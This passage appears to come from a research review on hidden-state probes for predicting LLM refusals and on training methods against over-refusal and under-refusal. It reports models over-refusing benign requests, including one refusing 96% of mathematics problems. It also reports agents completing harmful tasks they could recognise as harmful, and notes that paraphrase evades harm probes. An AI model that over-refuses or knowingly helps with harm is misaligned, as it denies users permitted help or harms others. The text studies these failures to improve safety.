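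Differences between languages may be a natural example. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages that refuses harmful requests less reliably outside English. In its middle layers, the harmfulness directions for English and the five Indian languages they tested have an average cosine similarity of 0.90. They conclude that the model detects the harm in every language and that the failure comes later.

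The cosine shows that the directions are similar, but it doesn't measure the strength of the signal, which was weaker in the Indian languages. The gap between the average harmful and benign request was 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, and probes for harm were about seven percentage points less accurate in those languages. Some harmful requests in them could therefore have readings low enough to count as the first kind of under-refusal, and Sarvam-30B may well have both kinds.

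Another way to test whether a model recognizes harm is to ask it. Bugaud (2026), in *Unpredictable Safety*, gave five open models 140 harmful scenarios in two forms, one asking the model to identify the harm and the other asking for help causing it. The share of cases in which a model clearly identified the harm and also gave substantial help ranged from 4% for human trafficking to 79% for surveillance. Products based on closed models helped much less often, from an average of 0.2% of requests for Claude Opus 4.7 to 12.6% for GPT-4.1.

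These figures show that a model can help with something it is able to identify as harmful. They don't show that it detected the harm while helping. It might have identified the harm only because the first form of each scenario instructed it to look for harm, in which case the under-refusal could still be of the first kind.

*SEAM* (2026) studies behavior closer to the moment of decision, in agents that carry out tasks on a computer. When shown the relevant pages and asked whether the agent should stop, models with reasoning switched on answered yes for 90–97% of harmful tasks and 9–15% of matched harmless ones. The agents still went ahead with many of the harmful tasks. Asking them just before the final step reduced harmful actions by only 11.5 percentage points with reasoning and 5.3 without it.

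At that last step, agents said to stop in 29–45% of harmful tasks when the warning sign was on the current page, but in only 2–14% when they had read it several screens earlier. An agent can therefore recognise the harm when it sees all the pages together but miss it when it acts. To tell which kind of under-refusal has occurred, a researcher would need to take the harm reading at the point of action as well as at the start of the task.

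## Checking the score against wording effects and simpler predictors

A hidden-state score also reflects differences in wording between harmful and benign requests, so it can predict refusals without measuring how harmful a request is. A simple word count might then predict refusals just as well, making the hidden states unnecessary.

### How probes fail on unfamiliar requests

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested what probes for harmful requests learn. They trained support vector machines on the last token's hidden state at the last layer, in seven open chat models with 4 to 72 billion weights.

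Wang and colleagues trained each probe to separate one benign dataset from one harmful one. The probes classified other requests from the same two datasets with accuracy above 98%. The researchers then trained probes on Alpaca and one of two harmful datasets, and tested them on requests from other sources.

| Test requests | Accuracy across models |
|---|---|
| From the training datasets | 98.8–100% |
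| Dolly (benign) | 79–95% |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 0–30.5% |
| AdvBench (harmful) | 0.4–43.4% |

The probes classified most of the new harmful requests as benign. Using larger models did not help, and one of the probes for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model missed every HarmBench request. Probes on the first and middle layers also failed, as did probes on models that had not yet been trained for chat or safety.

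For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers using only how often words and short phrases appear in each group. They scored 84–100% on familiar data, mostly above 95%. Vocabulary alone is therefore almost enough to tell these datasets apart, so a probe's high accuracy on them is weak evidence that it detects harm.

One test to separate harm from sentence form used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8–37% of these altered requests as benign. GPT-4o then paraphrased the altered requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, and the share classified as benign rose to 83–100%. The probes also classified 40–80% of XSTest's safe questions as harmful.

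Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn typical phrasings and trigger words. *The Illusion of Intent* reports a similar failure, in which removing the most predictive words lowered AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. That is much worse than guessing, so the probe still separated the two groups but ranked them in the wrong order, perhaps because the remaining words were associated with the opposite group.

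### Problems with this evidence

The accuracy figures depend on a fixed cutoff, so they can make a probe look worse than it is at ranking requests. Suppose a probe flags every request that scores above 0, and unfamiliar benign requests score −3 while unfamiliar harmful ones score −1. Its accuracy on the harmful requests is 0%, but its AUROC is 1.0 because it ranks every harmful request above every benign one. Wang and colleagues do not report AUROC. The same problem affects the experiment with the altered requests, which could have scored well below the originals and still been above the cutoff.

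The recovery after paraphrasing is also hard to interpret because the probes tended to classify unfamiliar requests as benign even when they were harmful. Paraphrasing might have worked just by making the requests unfamiliar. Paraphrasing the original harmful requests too would be a useful control. If the probes still flagged those, they would be detecting something beyond phrasing.

A model may still recognise harm when a probe fails. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were harmful, the models answered correctly 96.5–100% of the time, including on the datasets where the probes failed.

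Despite these problems, the results are a good reason not to trust a probe as a harm detector just because it works on familiar data. It is less clear what they imply for predicting refusals, because Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the models refused the requests.

### When a superficial score could still predict refusals

If a model refuses benign requests because of their wording, a score that reflects the same wording could predict those refusals well. Xue and colleagues found that safety training can lead models to associate refusal with the harmless parts of harmful requests, such as asking for help with a video. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) also finds that false refusals vary with the instructions around a text. When judging offensiveness, several models refused more often if the prompt did not force them to choose an answer, but the wording made little difference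 on a logical inference task.

To find out whether a score and a model's refusals depend on the same cues, a researcher would need to vary the harmfulness and phrasing of requests separately and record both the scores and the refusals.

| | Phrasing typical of harmful datasets | Ordinary phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Original request | Paraphrased original |
| Benign content | Request with the harm replaced | Paraphrase with the harm replaced |

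Wang and colleagues tested every combination of content and phrasing except harmful content in ordinary phrasing. Suppose that in a full version of the experiment, the score flags 75% of the benign requests phrased like typical harmful ones and 5% of those with ordinary phrasing. If the model refuses 20% of the first group and 2% of the second, phrasing affects both the score and the refusals, so the score could be useful even though it doesn't measure harm. If the model refuses 1% of each group, the score is only detecting phrasing that doesn't affect refusals.

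The researcher should also check whether the requests with the largest drops in score after paraphrasing are the ones that the model stops refusing.

This experiment needs a model that makes many errors, because a strong model would probably answer a benign request, such as how to make bread, however it was phrased.

### Probes trained on more varied data

Probes can do much better on new requests if their training data include benign requests that resemble harmful ones. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest's contrasting safe and unsafe questions. Each test used a type of safe question that was missing from the training data, along with its unsafe counterpart.

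In the four base models, which had no chat training, the probes had AUROCs of 0.88–0.93, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.73. On OR-Bench, however, the probes had AUROCs of 0.67–0.84 and the best text-only classifier reached 0.64, so in one model the hidden states added very little. At their default cutoff, the probes also flagged 29–42% of OR-Bench's benign look-alikes, compared with at most 3% of everyday instructions.

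Tsatsos also found evidence that the cutoff is part of the problem. A cutoff that flagged 90% of XSTest's unsafe questions flagged only 19–34% of OR-Bench's harmful requests. A developer would have to reset the cutoff for each new source of requests, even if the probe still ranked the requests reasonably well.

#### Leaving out one dataset at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applies a stricter test to classifiers for malicious prompts. It trains a classifier on all the datasets except one, tests it on the held-out dataset, and repeats this for every dataset. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), which uses 29 datasets, the best type of probe had an average AUROC of 0.918 on the held-out dataset, compared with 0.998 on familiar data. This loss is much less severe than the near-zero accuracy that Wang and colleagues found. Results differed much more between datasets than between types of probe,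 so a probe with a good average can still fail completely on one kind of request.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, improved results on held-out datasets by adding an instruction to classify the request and reading the hidden state at the end of the instruction. The average gain was up to 4 AUROC points. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC on HarmBench rose from 81 to 91. Asking the model to sort requests into meaningless classes "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking it to label them "malicious" or "benign".

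This fits the finding that models can recognise harm when asked. But the added instruction changes the hidden state, so the score no longer describes the state from which the model would normally respond. A probe could therefore detect harm better without predicting refusal any better.

#### Google DeepMind's probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data included everyday requests, attacks, and benign security questions that resemble attacks, such as how a past data breach happened. All the test sets differed in some way from the training and tuning data.

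The table compares a simple linear probe, the probe selected for further tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to classify each request.

| Error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags ordinary coding requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags benign security look-alikes | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
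| Misses attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Even the linear probe flagged a far smaller share of look-alikes than the 40–80% that Wang and colleagues found on XSTest, though the two sets of questions are different. Despite the varied training data, a short attack barely affects the linear probe's score in a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens, because the probe averages over all the tokens. The selected probe instead uses the ten-token stretch with the highest score, but it still missed more than two-fifths of the attacks rewritten as stories.

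The cutoff also depends on which errors the developer considers most important. Because real attacks are rare, Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary requests 10 times the weight of missed attacks and 25 times the weight of false alarms on look-alikes. Any developer who chooses similar weights will accept a higher false-alarm rate on look-alikes, which are the requests that models are most likely to over-refuse.

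#### Anthropic's probes

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that Anthropic uses to detect help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The probe combines hidden states from every layer of the protected model. In a test on recorded attacks, it was almost as robust as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more benign scientific requests.

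The probe also shared fewer errors with the text classifiers than they shared with each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier worked better than combining two text classifiers, which suggests that hidden states contain useful information that a separate text classifier can miss.

In a trial on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. This means that about one in 110 of the exchanges the probe sent on was flagged. The probe takes little compute and is useful as a first filter, but it would cause far too many refusals if it made the final decision.

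These production systems show that the collapse Wang and colleagues found is avoidable, but they do not test the similarity hypothesis. Both companies trained their probes to recognise harm and evaluated them on that, not on predicting the model's own refusals. Anthropic's probe also monitors the response as the model writes it, so it uses more information than the request alone.

### Five baselines

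A similarity score is worth using only if adding it to simpler predictors improves the prediction. Tests should compare the score and the simpler predictors on the same requests and the same outcome, such as which benign requests the model refuses.

| Baseline | What it needs | What beating it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | The text | The score captures more than length |
| Word counts | The text and some labelled refusals | The score captures more than vocabulary |
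| An external text encoder | The text, another model and some labelled refusals | The model's own hidden states matter |
| First-token refusal probability | One pass through the model | The score adds to what the model's next word already reveals |
| The model's own forecast | A short written answer | The score adds to what the model can predict about itself |

Length is a poor predictor when the harmful and benign requests in a dataset are well matched. On XSTest, it separated unsafe from safe questions with an AUROC of only 0.508. It could do much better on a dataset that combines short everyday questions with long borderline ones. For under-refusal, the baselines should also include a rating of how openly each request states its purpose, because Gemma answered far more of Karne's indirect requests than of the direct ones.

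#### An external text encoder

Word counts are a weak baseline because they ignore much of what a sentence means. A stronger baseline is a classifier trained on the output of an external text encoder, a separate model that turns each request into a list of numbers. If this classifier predicts refusals as well as the studied model's hidden states do, the refusals depend on features that any good text encoder could extract, and the hidden states add nothing useful to the prediction.

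*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows that a probe's advantage can depend on the baseline, although the paper predicts answer correctness rather than refusal. The probe used hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning. For responses that had not yet stated an answer, its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.641 for word counts on the same text. However, the probe did not beat a fine-tuned language model, which was a stronger baseline than word counts.

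#### First-token refusal probability

The next baseline uses the fact that many refusals begin the same way. In *SDialog* (2025), Llama-3 8B gave the word "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token of its response to harmful requests. For harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", at 0.26. Arditi and colleagues estimate refusal by adding up the probabilities of a few tokens that often begin refusals.

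Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, used the probabilities of all possible first tokens to sort chats into refusals, greetings, thanks and ordinary conversation, with over 99% accuracy in five open models. However, they labelled every chat that ended in a harmful AdvBench request as a refusal, whether or not the model refused it. The result therefore shows that first-token probabilities separate harmful requests from ordinary ones, but it is only weak evidence of how well they predict refusals of borderline requests.

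This baseline will be hard to beat with a score from the last template token, because the model computes its first-token probabilities from the hidden state at that position. Both take one pass through the model, so a developer would have little reason to use the more complicated score unless it were more accurate.

A similarity score could support the hypothesis even if it doesn't beat this baseline. If a request's resemblance to harmful requests makes the model refuse, that resemblance will also raise the probability of a refusal's first token. The text baselines matter more for testing the hypothesis.

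The first token is less informative when refusals are partial or when the model reasons before it answers. Kainan and Zychlinski tested reasoning models by inserting an empty reasoning section, which removes the stage at which such models may decide to refuse. The method also confused refusals with requests that lacked information, such as an instruction to translate "the sentence below" when no sentence was included.

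#### The model's own forecast

A developer can also ask the model whether it will refuse. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* tested this in April 2026 with 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Each request had three wordings. The model predicted whether it would refuse and rated its confidence from 1 to 5, then responded to the request in a separate conversation.

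| Model | Accuracy, all requests | Accuracy, usually answered | Accuracy, usually refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% |

"Usually" means that the model did the same thing 60–80% of the time, normally for two of the three wordings. Always predicting the more common outcome would be right about 67% of the time on these requests. The score's predictions were somewhat more accurate than that for Claude, about as accurate for GPT-5.2, and no better or worse for Llama.

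The overall accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because most of the requests were easy to predict. The models answered nearly all the borderline requests and refused 57% of the likely harmful ones. If they also answered all the milder requests and refused all the clearly harmful ones, a rule that predicts refusal only for the top two of the five harm levels would be right about 93% of the time, which only Sonnet 4.5 clearly beats.

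Llama mainly erred by predicting too many refusals. Its forecasts were right for only 68.7% of the requests it consistently answered, so a developer using them to look for over-refusals would get many false alarms. Confidence ratings helped identify Sonnet 4.5's correct forecasts but not Llama's. Sonnet 4.5 gave the highest rating for 85% of requests and was right on 98.3% of those, while Llama was right 76.3% of the time at that rating.

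Despite these weaknesses, a forecast is an important baseline because it works for closed models, whose hidden states only the developer can read. It takes more compute than a single pass through the model, but less than generating and judging several full responses.

### A sound test

A fair test must not reward a score for detecting wording, topic or source, and it must strictly limit choices made after seeing the results. A test for over-refusal could work as follows.

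1. Choose the token, layer and measure on one set of requests, then keep them fixed. Chen and colleagues found that harmful and over-refused requests were separate at some middle layers but increasingly mixed in deeper ones, so the choice of layer can decide whether a similarity score seems to work.

2. Train the score and baselines on some topics and sources, and test them on others. All versions of a request should stay on the same side of the split.

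3. Compare refused benign requests with answered benign requests of the same type, and average the AUROC over the types.

4. Measure the value that the score adds. This means training one predictor on the baselines and another on the baselines plus the score, then comparing them on the same test requests:

   added value = AUROC(baselines + score) − AUROC(baselines).

5. Change the hidden states along the direction behind the score and check whether refusals change more than they do for control directions.

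The third step matters even when the comparison is only between hidden states. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares two kinds of refused request, those about facts the model lacks and those about harm, with matched control requests. At every layer, the requests in the control pairs were more similar to each other than those in the refused pairs. Without the controls, high similarity between the refused requests could easily have looked like a sign of refusal.

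The fourth step can change the conclusion. If the baselines have an AUROC of 0.90 and adding the score raises it to 0.91, the score is of little practical use, even if it reaches 0.88 on its own. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) uses a similar comparison to predict whether a model will admit that it doesn't know or give a wrong answer when asked a question it can't answer. Hidden states beat the best of four prompt-based baselines by 16.3 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B and 7.4 in Qwen3-1.7B. In Llama 3.2 3B, the gain was only 2.2 points, within the variation between test splits.

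Kazei also notes that this comparison slightly favours the probe, because its result is the best of 29 layers, while the baseline's is the best of only four.

#### Controls for interventions

Goel and colleagues compared removing the refusal direction with removing a random one, and the fifth step requires at least this comparison. A test should use many random directions, since a single one might have an unusually large or small effect. It should also use each random direction on its own to predict refusals, to show what AUROC an arbitrary direction would reach.

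Directions built from irrelevant labels are a stricter control because they come from real differences between requests. Tsatsos built 38 of them the same way as the supposed harm direction, using labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How" or is longer than most. If removing the "How" direction reduced refusals as much as removing the supposed harm direction, the drop in refusals would have little to do with harm.

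An intervention may also change the first words of a response without changing the rest. In Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei pushed the hidden state so that nearly every wrong answer began like a refusal, but only about a third of the full responses were refusals. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without pushing its hidden state, produced about the same share of refusals. Researchers should therefore judge complete responses and include a control that supplies only the opening words.

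### How many flagged requests are real errors

Even a score that passes this test can produce many false alarms, because over-refusals are rare. If a model refuses 200 of 10,000 benign requests, a score that catches 80% of the refused requests and wrongly flags 5% of the answered ones would produce 160 correct flags and 490 false alarms.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 160 | 40 | 200 |
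| Answered | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 flagged requests, or about 25%, are real over-refusals. If scores in each group are normally distributed with the same spread, this performance corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.96, higher than any of the results for suicide disclosures.

A 25% hit rate is very useful for choosing requests to test. About 160 of the 650 flagged requests would be over-refusals, compared with about 13 in a random sample of the same size, and testing the other 490 would waste some computing. But the rate is too low for the developer to count every flagged request as an over-refusal without testing it, because three-quarters of them would be requests that the model already answers.

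The precision falls further as models improve. If the model refused only 20 of the 10,000 requests, the same score would catch 16 of them and wrongly flag 499 others, so only 3% of the flags would be real errors. Keeping the precision at 25% while catching 16 would require wrongly flagging no more than 48 answered requests, a false-positive rate of about 0.5%.

Developers should run the same calculation on the baselines. If the first-token refusal probability also caught 160 of the original 200 over-refusals but wrongly flagged only 2% of the answered requests, 45% of its 356 flags would be actual over-refusals. Two predictors that both catch 80% of over-refusals can therefore require very different amounts of checking, so a developer should compare them at the number of requests the team can test.

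## Using the scores to guide safety training

Once developers know which requests a model is likely to get wrong, they can train it on those requests. Similarity scores can help them choose the training examples, decide how much each example counts, or change how the examples update the model's weights. Developers can also monitor the hidden states during training.

Training on almost any benign look-alikes should reduce over-refusal, so a drop in errors after training on examples chosen by their scores does not show that the scores helped. A fair test compares examples chosen by hidden-state similarity with the same number chosen at random or by similar wording. Few studies have made this comparison.

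### Choosing training examples

In safety training, Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 everyday requests from Alpaca with 248 benign ones, which were what was left of the harmful training requests after the harmful parts were removed. The table gives results for Llama3-Uncensored, a version of safety-trained Llama 3 that another developer had fine-tuned to remove refusals.

| Test | Before this training | Trained with Alpaca | Trained with the 248 requests |
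|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses Koala (ordinary dialogue) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refuses GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refuses JailbreakBench, benign half | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Refuses OR-Bench, hard subset | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Answers JailbreakBench, harmful half | 80% | 0% | 3% |
| Answers SORRY-Bench (harmful) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The 248 requests led to far fewer over-refusals and somewhat more under-refusals. However, the Alpaca version is a weak comparison because it refuses 96% of school mathematics problems, which is too many for a model to be deployed.

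Xue and colleagues also overstate the result in the text of the paper, writing that the method brings refusals "below the baseline level" when the new model refused more than the original one on every benign test. The summary scores are unreliable too, so it is safer to compare the individual rates. The paper defines each score as the mean of the average refusal rate and the average harmful-answer rate, but the scores for this experiment are the sum of the two. In a later table, the same original model has the same rates but a score of 70.72 instead of 89.95.

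JailbreakBench's harmful and benign requests are matched by theme, so the model's refusal rates on them can be used to measure how well it tells the two apart. Calculated from those rates, d′, a measure of this ability, was about 0.4 before training, 0.8 with Alpaca (counting the zero harmful answers as half an answer) and 1.7 with the 248 requests. The new data therefore made the model better at distinguishing harmful requests from benign ones, as well as less inclined to refuse.

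Xue and colleagues also trained the model on looser rewrites of the 248 requests. Refusals on Koala rose from 21.1% to 54.6% when the rewrites could drop one detail, and to 60.3% when they could drop any number. Harmful answers on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0% to 3.5% and 4.2%, respectively. These small departures from the harmful training requests removed nearly all the advantage over Alpaca on Koala.

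This is good evidence that closeness matters, but the model may instead have learned to answer requests that contain reassuring words. In the published example, the closest version asks how to retrieve documents "legally and securely", and the next version leaves out "legally". The experiment also does not test whether hidden states are a good way to choose examples, because GPT-4o made all the versions by editing text.

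#### Hidden-state selection against random selection

Pan and colleagues used RASS, their method for finding likely over-refusals from hidden states, to select 2,400 benign requests. They trained models on them with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. GPT-4o wrote the preferred responses, and the model's own responses were the rejected ones. For comparison, they trained the same models on requests drawn at random from the same kind of pool.

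| Model and test set | No extra training | Random requests | RASS requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, OR-Bench hard subset | 76.5% | 75.1% | 73.8% |
| LLaMA2, their own test set | 32.6% | 32.3% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5, OR-Bench hard subset | 52.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5, their own test set | 25.4% | 24.7% | 23.9% |

RASS beat random selection in all four comparisons, but by only 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points. On a test of about 1,000 requests, 1.3 points is about 13 requests, and the results have no margins of error. Training on randomly selected requests hardly helped either, so the training may have been too weak to reveal much difference between the two selection methods.

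Pan and colleagues conclude that the method preserves safety, but their training results cover only benign requests. A model that had simply become less willing to refuse would get the same results.

#### Training on both sides of the boundary

Training a model only on refusals can make it refuse many safe requests too. López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation, using responses the model itself had written when told to refuse. The trained model refused 84.8% of harmful political requests, up from 9.5%, but it also refused 74% of XSTest's safe questions, up from 2%.

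They then tested adding about 5,000 benign requests, each generated as a counterpart to a harmful request on the same subject. On 1,539 new pairs, over-refusal fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful requests fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. The model made about 443 fewer over-refusals and 64 more under-refusals. Its d′ rose from about 1.8 to 2.9, so it distinguished the harmful requests from the benign ones much better.

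A language model wrote these pairs without using hidden states. No version of the training used unpaired benign political requests instead, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the pairing. In a separate comparison, replacing another model's helpful answers with verified helpful answers from Qwen3-8B itself reduced over-refusal on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2%.

Filtering can also remove the examples that matter most for reducing under-refusal. When López-Ávila and colleagues asked the model for one refusal per harmful request, it failed to produce an acceptable one for 19.9% of the requests. Discarding these requests would remove many that the model is inclined to answer. Retrying with stronger instructions reduced the failures to 0.2%.

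### Giving harmful examples different weights

*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* uses similarity to weight each harmful example in training. The underlying method trains the model to move its hidden states for harmful material away from their original positions while keeping those for safe material in place. If benign look-alikes share hidden-state features with harmful requests, this can also move the look-alikes' hidden states and make the model refuse those benign requests.

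To reduce this effect, the researchers average the hidden states of 1,000 borderline requests from OR-Bench. They then measure the cosine similarity s between each harmful example and this average, and give example i the weight

w_i = exp(−s_i / T) / [exp(−s_1 / T) + … + exp(−s_n / T)],

where n is the number of examples in a training batch. The temperature T controls how strongly similarity affects the weights. For a batch of four examples with similarities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the weights are 0.18, 0.22, 0.27 and 0.33 when T is 1. When T is 0.1, the last example gets 86% of the total.

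Weighting reduced refusals on OR-Bench's hard subset from 74.7% to 54.6% in Llama-3-8B and from 50.0% to 30.4% in Mistral-7B. But harmful answers on WildGuardTest roughly doubled, from 6.4% to 12.9% in Llama and from 4.2% to 9.6% in Mistral. The weighting may cause some of this increase, because it gives the least weight to the harmful requests nearest to benign ones. According to the under-refusal prediction, these are the requests the model is most likely to answer.

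Similarity probably does not explain the whole effect. In the published formulas, each example has a weight of 1 without the method, but with it the weights add up to 1 across the batch. With a batch of four, the method therefore also cuts the average weight of a harmful example to a quarter. This weaker training on harmful examples could reduce over-refusal regardless of which examples got the larger weights.

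The temperature results are also hard to reconcile with an explanation based on similarity. At a temperature of 0.1, where similarity has the most influence, Llama refused 78.1% of the hard subset, more than without any weighting. Temperatures of 2 and 4 give nearly equal weights in the example above (0.21–0.29 and 0.23–0.27), yet Llama's refusal rates were 54.6% and 70.4%. Something other than the weights may have caused much of this difference. The published ablations lack two useful controls, one that gives every example a weight of ¼ and one that shuffles the calculated weights among the examples.

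The full method also trains on refusals that come after the opening words of a harmful answer. In Llama, it reduced average over-refusal from 40.3% to 25.4% and successful attacks from 13.7% to 8.6%. Both rates barely changed in Qwen2.5-7B. In Mistral, successful attacks fell from 46.1% to 12.2%, but over-refusal rose from 13.5% to 21.0%.

### Changing the updates

Chen and colleagues keep the full effect of harmful examples but change how the model learns from benign look-alikes. They found that the gradients of harmful examples point in similar directions, probably in part because refusals are repetitive. A few directions therefore capture most of what these gradients have in common.

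Their method, GOAL, finds the ten most important directions with singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a table of numbers. If V is a matrix with these directions as its columns, then P = VVᵀ keeps only the part of a gradient that lies along them. For each borderline request with a helpful answer, GOAL replaces the gradient g with

g̃ = g − Pg.

One method removes the part of each borderline example's gradient that points along the harmful gradients, and leaves the gradients of harmful and everyday examples unchanged. Suppose the model has only two weights and the harmful gradients all point along (1, 0). A borderline example with the gradient (3, 4) would then update the model with (0, 4).

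Keeping borderline updates away from the harmful directions doesn't guarantee fewer over-refusals. Harmful examples still push the model towards refusal, because their gradients stay the same. A small step of size η along g̃ also reduces the loss on the borderline example by only about η‖g̃‖² = 16η, compared with about 25η for an ordinary step. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the method helps.

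GOAL also adds a contrastive loss, which pulls examples from the same group together and pushes the harmful and borderline groups apart. For each harmful or borderline request, it compares the last token's hidden state in the final layer with stored states from both groups:

loss = log[1 + A × B]

A = the sum of exp[80a(s − 0.25)] over the other group, with a = max(0, s + 0.25)

B = the sum of exp[−80b(s − 0.75)] over the same group, with b = max(0, 1.25 − s).

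Here s is the cosine similarity between two requests. The loss is small when s is well below 0.25 for requests from different groups and well above 0.75 for requests from the same group.

#### How much the geometry added

Chen and colleagues trained each model on just 500 examples (200 harmful, 200 everyday and 100 borderline). They also fine-tuned the models without either geometric component, using borderline data built in the same way. The table gives the share of OR-Bench's hard subset that each version answered, so higher is better.

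| Model | Original | Plain fine-tuning | Projection only | Contrastive loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 62.3% | 58.1% | 66.0% | 64.0% | 70.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 26.5% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 69.0% | 77.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 20.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% | 66.0% | 73.0% |

In the two Llama models, plain fine-tuning produced most of the improvement, and the geometric components added another 11 to 14 points. In Gemma, plain fine-tuning made over-refusal slightly worse, while GOAL reduced it. The test requests come from the same source as some of the training data, but GOAL also helped on new sources. On OKTest, Llama-2-7B answered 97.0% of requests with GOAL, compared with 92.3% after plain fine-tuning.

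Any loss in safety was small. Llama-2-7B's safety score stayed at 96% on JailbreakBench and fell from 99.8% to 98.6% on a second collection. Gemma's score rose on both.

This is the best evidence that geometry can improve training, but the comparison does not show that the improvement depends on removing the harmful directions in particular. The main experiments don't test whether removing the ten main directions of the everyday examples' gradients would work as well. That would be a better control than removing ten random directions, which would account for almost none of the gradient because there are millions of trainable weights.

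Chen and colleagues also used hidden states to decide which layers to train. They measured how much more similar requests in the same group were to each other than harmful requests were to everyday ones, and picked the layers where this gap grew fastest. In Llama-2-7B, training only layers 12 to 22 took less computation than training all 32 and worked as well on the hard subset. It also worked much better there than training only the early or late layers.

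### Monitoring hidden states during training

Developers might also be able to detect growing over-refusal from changes in the hidden states as a whole. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces FlowLens, which uses principal component analysis to measure how concentrated the variation between hidden states is. For example, if the variances along four directions are 6, 2, 1 and 1, the first direction accounts for 60% of the total.

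As the share of safety examples in the training data rose from 0% to 40%, variation became concentrated in fewer directions and false refusals rose from 63% to 84%. False refusals were already very common without any safety examples, so those examples can't be the only cause.

Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to repetitive safety data. Its word choice had an entropy of 9.18, compared with 12.05 for general instructions. If these figures are in bits, they correspond to about 580 and 4,200 equally common tokens. But increasing the share of safety data also adds refusals to the training mix, which could increase over-refusal even if their wording were varied. Keeping the share at 40% and varying only the wording would separate the two explanations.

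In the same study, a training penalty on concentrated variation in the middle layers reduced false refusals by more than 35 percentage points without lowering scores on general benchmarks. This result makes it more plausible that concentration contributes to over-refusal, although the penalty could also work by weakening what the model learns from the safety data. Anyone who uses the penalty should check that the model still refuses harmful requests.

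A developer could use such a measure to detect that training is going wrong, but not to identify which requests the model will refuse. The measure may also miss part of the problem, since Maskey and colleagues found that over-refusals vary along more directions than refusals of harmful requests. They warn that changing only a few directions may target the wrong ones.

### Linking harmfulness to refusal

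*HARC* aims to reduce under-refusal by making signs of harm in the hidden states lead more reliably to refusal. It measures p_harm, the cosine similarity between the last instruction token's hidden state and the harmfulness direction, and p_refuse, the cosine similarity between a later template token's hidden state and the refusal direction. For a harmful request, the loss is

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refuse),

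which pushes both similarities up to at least the margin m. For a harmless request, the loss is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_refuse), which pushes both down to zero or below.

HARC applies the same losses to the average hidden state of the first 32 response tokens, because a model may detect harm only after it starts responding. Two more loss terms train the model to refuse harmful requests and penalise changes in its responses to benign ones.

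Training raises both similarities on the same harmful requests, which links them indirectly even though the formula doesn't tie one to the other. In the trained layers, the harmfulness and refusal directions became much more similar. Directions from the original model gradually become outdated during training, so HARC recalculates them every 200 steps and combines 30% of the new direction with 70% of the old one.

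The researchers tested the models on harmful requests disguised by four attack methods, and on XSTest's safe questions.

| Model and error | Original | Plain fine-tuning | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, answers disguised harmful requests | 43.0% | 15.7% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refuses safe questions | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, answers disguised harmful requests | 63.2% | 25.7% | 13.3% |
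| Qwen2.5-7B, refuses safe questions | 9.1% | 33.9% | 2.6% |

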